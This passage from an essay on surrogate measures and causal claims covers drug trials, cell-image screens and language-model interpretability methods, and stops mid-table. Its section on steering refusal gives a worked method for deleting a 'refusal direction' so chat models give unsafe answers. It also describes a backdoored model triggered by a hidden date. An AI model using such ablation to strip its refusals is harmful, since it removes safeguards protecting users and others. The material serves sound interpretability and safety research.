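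Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent, caused two thirds of the deaths. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and continued with moricizine alone.

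A graph with two common causes can explain the result:

extra beats ← damaged heart → death

extra beats ← drug → death

A damaged heart produces extra beats and is also more likely to fail, so the beats predict death in untreated patients. Suppressing the beats does not repair the heart, which explains why the drugs might not help. But the drugs also killed people, so they must have increased the risk of death in some other way. The researchers did not know the mechanism when they reported the final results.

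The trial randomised the drugs, not the beats, so it does not show that extra beats are harmless. Suppressing them may have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused more in other ways. The heart recordings were a valid measure of extra beats in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, and the drugs did reduce the beats. But doctors wrongly assumed that reducing a patient's extra beats would lower the risk of death to that of patients who naturally had fewer.

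### Screens for a healthy appearance

Many drug screens rely on a similar assumption. Researchers photograph diseased and healthy cells, compute a score that separates them, and look for compounds that make diseased cells score like healthy ones. The score is a surrogate for the cells' recovery, and its usefulness depends on whether compounds that improve it also improve function. To test this, researchers have to compare changes in score with changes in function across many compounds.

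Asp, Rietdijk and colleagues (2026), in *A host-centric morphological profiling approach to identify repurposed antiviral drugs*, made this comparison with 5,275 compounds. They infected monkey kidney cells with the virus that causes COVID-19 and scored each compound by how closely the treated cells resembled uninfected ones. They also used an antibody to count infected cells and tested separately whether each compound kept infected cells alive.

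Of the 150 compounds with the best appearance scores, 86 also reduced infection by more than 40 per cent, but only 57 prevented at least 15 per cent of the loss of living cells that the virus caused. Those 57 are still far more than the about six expected among 150 compounds chosen at random. But 52 of the 150 failed both of these tests.

Across all compounds, the appearance score correlated at −0.78 with the infection rate but at only 0.21 with protection from cell death. The score follows infection much better than survival. Part of the difference may arise because the appearance score and the infection rate came from the same wells. A well that happened to receive fewer infected cells would look healthier and also have a lower infection rate. Asp and colleagues suggest that the survival test may also have differed in sensitivity and timing.

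They then tested 324 promising compounds from all three tests on human lung cells. This time they also checked for phospholipidosis, a build-up of fatty molecules that many drugs cause as a side effect. Phospholipidosis can suppress a virus in a dish without making the drug useful to patients, so they excluded compounds that caused much of it from the final list of 74 candidates.

Sakakibara, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free morphology-based phenotypic analysis of spinal and bulbar muscular atrophy*, ran a smaller study on mouse muscle cells with the mutation that causes this inherited muscle-wasting disease. They summarised the cells' shapes in 12 numbers and tested five compounds. Only naratriptan, a drug that acts on serotonin receptors, clearly made the cells look like the controls. It was also the only compound that reduced leakage of an enzyme from damaged cells. This agreement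 between appearance and cell damage is encouraging, but the study used three samples per group, and less leakage does not mean that a muscle can contract more strongly.

A compound can also change how diseased cells look without making them look healthy. Serrano, Li and Way therefore compute two scores in *Single-cell hit calling in high-content imaging screens with Buscar* (2026). The first is the remaining distance from healthy cells, where 0 is full recovery and 1 is the distance of untreated diseased cells. The second is the share of features that do not normally differ between diseased and healthy cells but differ after treatment.

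They tried this on cells from failing hearts, using a compound that blocks a signal involved in scarring. The cells' distance from health fell only to 0.90, and 26 per cent of the features that should have stayed the same changed. The compound also moved healthy cells to a distance of 0.68, so it changed their appearance considerably. The second score, the percentage of features changed unintentionally, is a useful warning of side effects, but only those visible in the images. A toxic effect on the heart's rhythm, for example, might not appear in them.

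### A drug that passed the tests in cells and mice

The drug REC-994, also known as tempol, came from a screen that tested function. Cerebral cavernous malformations are clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain that can bleed. Some patients inherit the disease through a fault in the CCM2 gene. *Strategy for identifying repurposed drugs for the treatment of cerebral cavernous malformation* (Gibson et al., 2015) describes a four-step search for a treatment. The researchers suppressed CCM2 in human blood-vessel cells, which disrupted the junctions between the cells and produced thick internal fibres. According to the project's grant summary on Grantome, the plan was to use machine learning to analyse images of the cells and find drugs that reversed such changes.

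The later steps tested whether layers of cells formed a better barrier and whether blood vessels in the skin of mice leaked less, and they included brain scans of the mice. The review *Bringing CCM into a dish* describes tempol and a form of vitamin D as the promising candidates that resulted. Tempol was therefore selected based on function as well as appearance.

Recursion then tested the drug in 62 patients, who received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025) reports that after a year the lesions had shrunk in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose and 28 per cent of those on placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, that is roughly ten patients compared with six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* adds that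 neither patients nor their doctors reported an improvement.

The trend disappeared when the trial continued, including among patients who switched from placebo to the high dose. Recursion stopped the trial in May 2025 after finding no significant improvement in brain scans or patients' functioning. The patients' organisation took over development a year later, as it announced in *REC-994 Assets Transferred*. The results do not show which step failed. The drug may work in mice but not in people, or it may help prevent lesions without shrinking existing ones.

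### Opacity and missing evidence

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that nobody fully understands the networks behind such scores. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that researchers can learn about the world from a network whose workings are largely opaque. She thinks opacity limits them less than link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

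Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records but had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because of routine screening, since having a test that many people receive is weak evidence of illness. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers saw its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the style of the photographs.

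The arrhythmia trial supports Sullivan's view that opacity is not the main obstacle, because a count of extra heartbeats is easy to understand and still misled doctors. The REC-994 case also supports her view, because biologists could name the cell junctions and fibres that the screen was meant to restore.

But the evidence linking extra beats to death was strong. Doctors lacked evidence about the effect of suppressing the beats with these drugs. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that a trained network already has an empirical basis, but that researchers are uncertain about the causal mechanism behind the dependencies it has found. This account describes the arrhythmia case more precisely. Jensen's disagreement with Sullivan is partly about words, though, since Sullivan also wants evidence that the causes a model identifies operate in the real system.

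Opacity can also make the missing evidence harder to collect. If a laboratory does not know whether its classifier uses graininess or blur, it does not know which to change in the cells. Sullivan thinks heat maps reveal enough about what a network uses, but Lamiable's and Eckstein's groups found that such maps can be impossible to interpret on microscope images.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity does not weaken the justification for a hypothesis if researchers use the network only to suggest the hypothesis and justify it by other means. In his main example, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, which suggested that the two were connected. The mathematicians identified the most important inputs, formulated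 a conjecture, revised it after finding counterexamples, and then proved it with a proof that does not depend on the network.

In drug discovery, a randomised trial can confirm a prediction much as a proof confirms a conjecture in mathematics. The REC-994 trial would have been equally informative wherever the idea for the drug had come from. However, a poor score still wastes trials on the wrong drugs, and a good drug that the score ranks low may never reach a trial. Testing a drug also demands more of people than discarding a bad conjecture does, since patients in the REC-994 trial took part for a year or more.

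Duede's defence also requires the justification to be independent of the network's output. Asp and colleagues partly departed from this when they used an appearance score again in their second round to choose the final candidates. Testing the compounds in a different kind of cell guards against peculiarities of the first kind, but a drug that merely made infected cells look normal could pass both rounds.

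When a laboratory uses a score as a readout, the score is the evidence, so Duede's defence does not apply. If the laboratory concludes from a fall in the score that a drug reduced mitochondrial damage, it has to justify the score. It could damage mitochondria to known degrees with two unrelated chemicals, repair them in some wells, and compare the score with a direct measurement of the damage. It would also have to repeat the comparison in cells treated with the drug, in case the drug changes the score in some other way.

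## What changes when the measured system is a neural network

The causal claim should be much easier to test when the measured system is a neural network, because a researcher can set any internal number to any value without disturbing the calculations that came before it. In a cell, by contrast, a chemical that damages the mitochondria usually changes other things too. Many recent experiments that change a network's internal numbers use language models, which are networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

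The numbers that a network computes between its input and its output are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from these activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a request is harmful. The simple classifiers that identified hospitals from the embeddings of tissue images were probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

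Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score depends on how far the activations lie along it.

The network now takes the place of the cells, and the probe takes the place of the classifier. Suppose a language model refuses harmful requests, and a probe on one of its middle layers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The four claims become:

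| Claim | For a probe that detects harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Model claim | Moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the probe's score |
| Effect claim | Making a request harmful moves the activations along that direction |
| Cause claim | Moving the activations along that direction changes whether the language model refuses |
| Measurement claim | The score varies because the harmfulness of the requests varies |

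For a linear probe, the model claim is true by definition. People who say a language model "uses" a property usually mean the cause claim.

### Two kinds of probe

A probe for a property of the input text infers that property from the activations the text produces. It is an anti-causal decoder, like the classifier in the plate experiment, so by rules S3 and S4 it does not show which activations the property affects. Even if the property affects an activation, that activation may have no effect on the rest of the network.

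A probe that predicts later behaviour, such as a refusal, belongs to the response-based design. Rules R3 and R4 are just as inconclusive, because a middle layer can predict a refusal without contributing to it:

middle-layer activation ← earlier layer → refusal

Researchers can also reverse the probe and predict a network's activations from properties such as the speaker's identity. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that process speech and text. Ordinary probes on one speech network identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but we cannot tell from these figures which property shapes the activations more. An ordinary probe for grammatical category may simply be recognising words that nearly always belong to one category.

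Shen and colleagues' encoding probe predicts the activations from all the properties together. They then leave out one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Grammar and word identity each improved the prediction in a way that the other did not. But nobody randomises the grammar of ordinary sentences, so rule S1 does not apply. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot show what the network does with either property.

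### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a similar debate about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the common inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. The usual justification is that neurons probably take something like a weighted sum of each other's signals. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so the brain should be able to extract any information that the classifier can.

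Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false, because a linear classifier exploits any difference it can find, whether or not the brain uses it. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of this region. But the scans are too coarse to separate the groups of neurons that prefer different orientations. The classifier may be using chance differences in how the scanner samples those groups, or responses to the edges of the picture.

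Higher decoding accuracy does not identify which region performs the computation. In one study, accuracy was 86 per cent in the primary visual cortex and 65 per cent in a region specialised for motion, but other studies had found that even motion was easier to decode from the primary visual cortex. Failure to decode information from a region is also weak evidence that the region does not represent it. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys showed that some regions strongly represent the identity of faces, yet classifiers could not decode it from scans of the same regions.

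Supporters of the dictum can reply that decoding sometimes predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people judged shapes while researchers scanned their brains. A classifier could decode the category from earlier visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a region involved in recognising objects only when the answer was correct. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence, but information in a region can correlate with behaviour and still be in a form that the brain cannot use directly.

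Some researchers prefer to test a model of how people decide. If decisions take longer near the boundary between categories, patterns far from the classifier's boundary should go with fast responses, and two studies found this. But this is still a correlation, which attention, for example, could produce by both sharpening the pattern and speeding up the response.

The argument for the dictum is stronger in artificial networks, because units in the next layer really do compute weighted sums. A linear probe therefore computes something the next layer could compute, but this does not show that it does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that researchers can settle such questions by making precise changes to the network, which neuroscientists often cannot do with a brain.

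### Control tasks and information removal

Language model researchers first worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag.

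A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The larger probe's success on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on tags unrelated to grammar. The control also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags, but the second gave a larger gap between real and random tags.

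*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe only memorises. In any case, the control tests how much the probe can learn by itself, so a probe that passes may still be reading information that the language model never uses.

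To test whether a language model uses the information a probe finds, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020, *Amnesic Probing*) removed that information and checked whether the model still worked. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction or directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

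They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 90% | 12% | 56% |
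| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 7% | 12% |

The probe predicted phrase boundaries accurately, yet removing the information about them did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal. The last row is hard to interpret because the method deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful.

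These results come from words that BERT could see. BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden words, and phrase boundaries mattered slightly for that task. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. Earlier layers may also have already used the boundaries.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that the removal method makes random changes to the activations as well as the intended ones, and that mean projection and LEACE, two newer methods, are more precise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that unchanged performance after removal does not prove that the network wasn't using the information, since it may have a second copy or another route to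 the same answer.

A probe can be useful without supporting a causal claim. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a language model that behaved dangerously when given a hidden trigger, such as a date. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from the average difference in the model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Scores along this direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, with an AUC above 0.99.

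The score can work as an alarm for this trigger without playing a causal role in the behaviour. Calling it a measure of dangerous intent is a measurement claim and requires more evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two groups. If so, the score may be responding to the trigger itself rather than dangerous intent.

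### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching tests the cause claim by copying activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a language model refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's car but will explain how to break into one's own. A researcher measures refusal by the log-odds that the reply begins with a refusal, which are 4 for the neighbour's car and −3 for one's own. The test then has four steps:

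1. Run the model on the question about the neighbour's car and save its activations.
2. Run it on the question about one's own car and record the refusal score.
3. Run it on one's own car again, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. The later layers continue from the changed numbers.
4. Compare the new refusal score with the scores from the two unaltered runs.

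If the new score is 1.9, the copied activations have restored

(1.9 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 0.7

or 70 per cent of the difference. Repeating the test for other layers and words shows where copying has the largest effect.

If a state restores the behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it causally relevant "on the tested distribution", meaning for prompts like those in the test. But copying all the activations at one place transfers every difference between the prompts, including whether they mention a neighbour at all. Researchers can instead copy only the part that lies along a probe's direction. If the reply still changes, that is evidence that the direction itself affects the reply.

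### Steering refusal

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of copying them from another prompt. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found their direction by correlation, as the difference between two averages:

r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

With only two activations, the averages might be (4, 5) and (1, 1), so r = (3, 4). To induce refusal, a program adds a multiple of r to the activations while the model processes a request. Adding r once changes a harmless request's activations from (2, 0) to (5, 4).

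To prevent refusal, the program deletes whatever part of the activations lies along r:

new h = h − (h · r / r · r) × r

For a harmful request at (5, 4), h · r is 31 and r · r is 25. The program subtracts 1.24 × r, which leaves (1.28, −0.96). The result has no component along r.

Arditi and colleagues tested several chat models on 100 harmful instructions before and after deleting the direction at every layer and every word. The models initially refused nearly all the instructions, but after the deletion they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

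The experiments support a causal claim, because changing the activations changed the replies. They give researchers a way to raise or lower refusal on the kinds of prompt tested. But other directions can also control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of language models' safety in several languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found infinite families of such directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had a different direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. When the researchers deleted directions, other components of refusal remained, which is evidence against refusal depending on any single direction.

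The name "refusal direction" may also cover two different properties. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and showed that the two have separate effects. Some attacks stop a language model from refusing even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests could therefore detect harm well but predict refusal poorly.

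Researchers can find candidates for steering by comparing a model before and after further training. They look for features that have become more active, then change those features to see whether the new behaviour depends on them. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that used this approach to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. The comparison alone would not have been enough, since a feature can look new only because training has slightly rotated its direction, and even a truly new feature may have no effect on the behaviour.

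### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's three levels to decide how much such experiments support. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity that would answer their question, and then to check whether the evidence rules out every other answer. Their main example is refusal:

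| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
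| Counterfactual | For a prompt that got past the refusal, which change would have caused one? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same holds for other prompts |

Three case studies apply the scheme to common methods. In one, researchers patch some components, see the behaviour change and call those components the mechanism. The experiment shows that changing these components is sufficient to shift the output on average, but not that they are necessary for the behaviour or that no other components could produce the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend also disrupting the components in runs where the behaviour normally occurs.

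Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. More than one dictionary can reproduce the same activations accurately, and the features may not match the concepts they are named after.

The remaining case is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations and observe how its behavior changes. Joshi and colleagues argue that even if a direction reliably makes a model more honest, it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Before concluding that the model represents honesty, they would want the direction to work on other kinds of input, change little besides honesty, and combine predictably with other interventions.

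Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim because it means that a particular reply would have been different without the component. Nobody can check such a claim directly in a cell. Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt again with the component removed, which shows whether the claim is true for that prompt and that method of removal. But setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt can give three different results, so researchers have to decide which method counts as removing it.

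They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of networks. For each claim, they recorded the level of the method and the level that the wording implied:

gap = level of the claim − level of the method, or 0 if that is negative

Probing counted as evidence at the association level and patching as evidence at the intervention level. The word "mediates" implied a claim at the intervention level, while "encodes" and "the circuit" implied one at the counterfactual level. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded at a higher level than their method supported, 76 of them by one level and 23 by two. Papers that searched for circuits, meaning groups of components that together produce a behaviour, had the most of these mismatches. The share of mismatched claims was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers.

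These figures measure how a reader could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the share fell to 47 per cent. Their paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, although their coding placed it two levels higher. Barez and colleagues also accept "encoded" as a proper conclusion from a probe. Much of the gap could therefore be a disagreement about what "encode" means.

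A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it with fixed instructions. In this repeat, Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9 per cent of claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the seven models agreed at 0.66 on the level of the method and at 0.56 on the level of the claim. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement.

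Agreement on confidence was only 0.11. The main coder was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but the other models' ratings give little support for the idea that those claims are harder to judge.

### What is easier than in cells

If the researcher fixes any random choices, a language model gives the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. The researcher can therefore compare the same run with and without a change, which a biologist cannot do with a treated cell. Any difference beyond rounding must come from the change.

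The researcher can also record every activation, so the hidden damage in the cell-death example has no exact counterpart. But these recordings do not show how the activations divide into meaningful variables, or which combination of them, if any, corresponds to harmfulness.

Setting an activation is also more precise than giving a cell a drug, which may have side effects. A change to one layer of a network cannot affect earlier layers, and the researcher can hold any later activation at its original value to block one route to the output.

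Testing 10,000 prompts on one network still gives a sample of one network, just as 10,000 cells from one donor give a sample of one donor. That is enough for a claim about that network, but a claim about language models in general requires testing several networks.

### Mixed directions and backup routes

A steering direction r contains every average difference between the two groups of prompts used to compute it. If the harmful requests were also blunter than the harmless ones, r includes bluntness, and adding r may change the tone of the reply as well as whether the model refuses. For example, if r = harm + 0.5 × bluntness, a probe could detect only harm, but steering with r always adds both. Matching the prompts across the two groups reduces this problem in the same way that matched sampling reduces confounding.

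Backup routes can hide a real cause. Suppose either of two components is enough to make the model refuse:

refusal = component A or component B

Suppose a network has two features, A and B, either of which is enough to make it refuse a prompt. If both are active, deleting only one doesn't stop the refusal, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Deleting both would stop the refusal. Cells compensate for missing genes in similar ways, but in a network the researcher can test many combinations of deletions on the same prompt.

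### The right answer by an unused route

An intervention can also push activations outside their natural range. In the example with two activations, an average harmless request lies at 1.4 along r and an average harmful one at 6.4. Deleting the direction sets this value to 0, which may be lower than any real request produces. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that such changes can activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs of that kind.

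A single unit can be such a pathway. Suppose that it computes

output = max(0, input − 3.2)

and that its input never exceeds 3 on ordinary prompts. Its output is then always 0. If steering raises the input to 5, the output becomes 1.8, and if the unit favours refusal, the model may refuse because of a unit that plays no part in its normal refusals. The researcher would see the predicted result and credit the wrong mechanism.

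In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. They then intervened on the activations to change the grammatical number of a verb or the gender of a pronoun. When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched the planted pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through those pathways rather than the mechanism the model normally uses.

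On the pronoun task, two measures of how far altered activations lie from normal ones did worse than chance, in all four models, at detecting interventions that used planted pathways. The activations these interventions produced tended, if anything, to lie closer to normal ones.

Liu and Chen therefore tested units later in the network, holding each one within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified the wrong-mechanism successes with AUCs between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A refined version helped in some cases but scored 0.48, no better than chance, for pronouns in the model Qwen2.5-7B.

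Searching for the most effective intervention increases the risk. Liu and Chen trained a direction so that swapping the activations along it between two prompts would also swap the answers. This training rewards the right answer regardless of which pathway produces it. In models with planted pathways of the easily detected kind, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways.

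In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did in one setting of the verb task. In that setting, a deliberate stress test, the researchers barred the search from using the direction that normally controls the answer and the main directions in which the activations vary. The low figures for the other models are reassuring about ordinary patching, but they don't count interventions that rely only on abnormal combinations of units, each within its normal range.

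## Control tests: untrained networks and rival explanations

Researchers can also use a negative control to test a method of analysis, by running the method on a system that cannot contain what they are looking for, such as the dead fish in the best-known example.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations with rest periods in between, and asking it what each person was feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each voxel, a small block of the scan, differed between photographs and rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels. They found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in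 its spinal column.

A voxel that does not respond to the photographs still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing that threshold. A typical brain scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. Counting only voxels that pass in clusters removes some of these false positives, but neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives also tend to cluster.

Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the expected share of false positives among the active voxels, and the other limits the chance of even one false positive. Neither correction left any active voxels, even with the limit raised from 5 to 25 per cent.

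The salmon study exposed one specific error, running thousands of tests without correcting for their number. Most brain researchers already made this correction, which appeared in 193 of the 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008. The correction does not prevent the circular analysis that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described.

### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar but deeper problem. An untrained network has the same layers and units as a trained one, but its weights are random. The paper collects cases where interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. Heat maps still looked sensible after researchers randomised a classifier's weights. Probes recovered properties of the input from random networks, sparse autoencoders found features that people could name,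 and circuit-discovery methods found circuits. One group proved that methods for matching a network to a simple algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

The paper also reports new tests of probes. In one, a linear probe on BERT had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights and computed

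p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT. However, it did not do significantly better on the trained BERT than on the random copies at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers.

Probes work on random networks because the activations still depend on the input words. If "dreadful" always enters as the same list of numbers, random layers will turn it into other numbers that a probe can learn to recognise. The probe really can tell the reviews apart, so correcting for the number of tests would not help, but it would be a mistake to attribute the probe's success to BERT's training.

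A similar test with grammatical categories gave a significant result only for BERT's middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but random layers would have preserved about as much of it. The trained network may also use information that it merely passes on, so failing this test is not evidence against a causal claim.

The last test concerned the location of places around the world. A probe on the word embeddings of the model Pythia-160m, the lists of numbers that stand for words as they enter the network, explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure was about 38 per cent. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network, but much of the "map" was already in the embeddings. (Those embeddings were themselves trained, so the map is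 still something the model learned.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Since single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, one hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations x and computes how active each of its m features is:

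z = f(W × x + c)

Here W and c are adjustable numbers, and in the simplest version f replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d₁ to dₘ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant b:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

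The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes feature activity, with strength λ, which pushes most features to zero for any given input. Some designs, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 73,728 directions, or features, to describe 2,304 activations at one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. That is too many to name by hand, so researchers use other language models. One reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. The accuracy of those predictions is the automatic interpretability score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that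 its features consistently outscored the baselines, especially in early layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether a high interpretability score requires a trained network. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. As a control, they gave a word a new set of random numbers each time it occurred, and the score fell to near chance.

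The control suggests that the high scores come from features tied to particular words. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a random network can supply one as long as "Tuesday" always enters in the same form. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, while most features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. The descriptions of the random networks' features may therefore be accurate, but the score does not show whether a feature reflects anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

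### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, three designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

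They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, holding some of the autoencoders' parts at random values. The table shows how much of the variance each version reproduced with the JumpReLU design, and how each scored on a fact-editing test with the BatchTopK design. An edit in this test might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

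| Version | What stays random | Variance reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction stays near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | The directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine what activates each feature | 0.60 | 0.63 |

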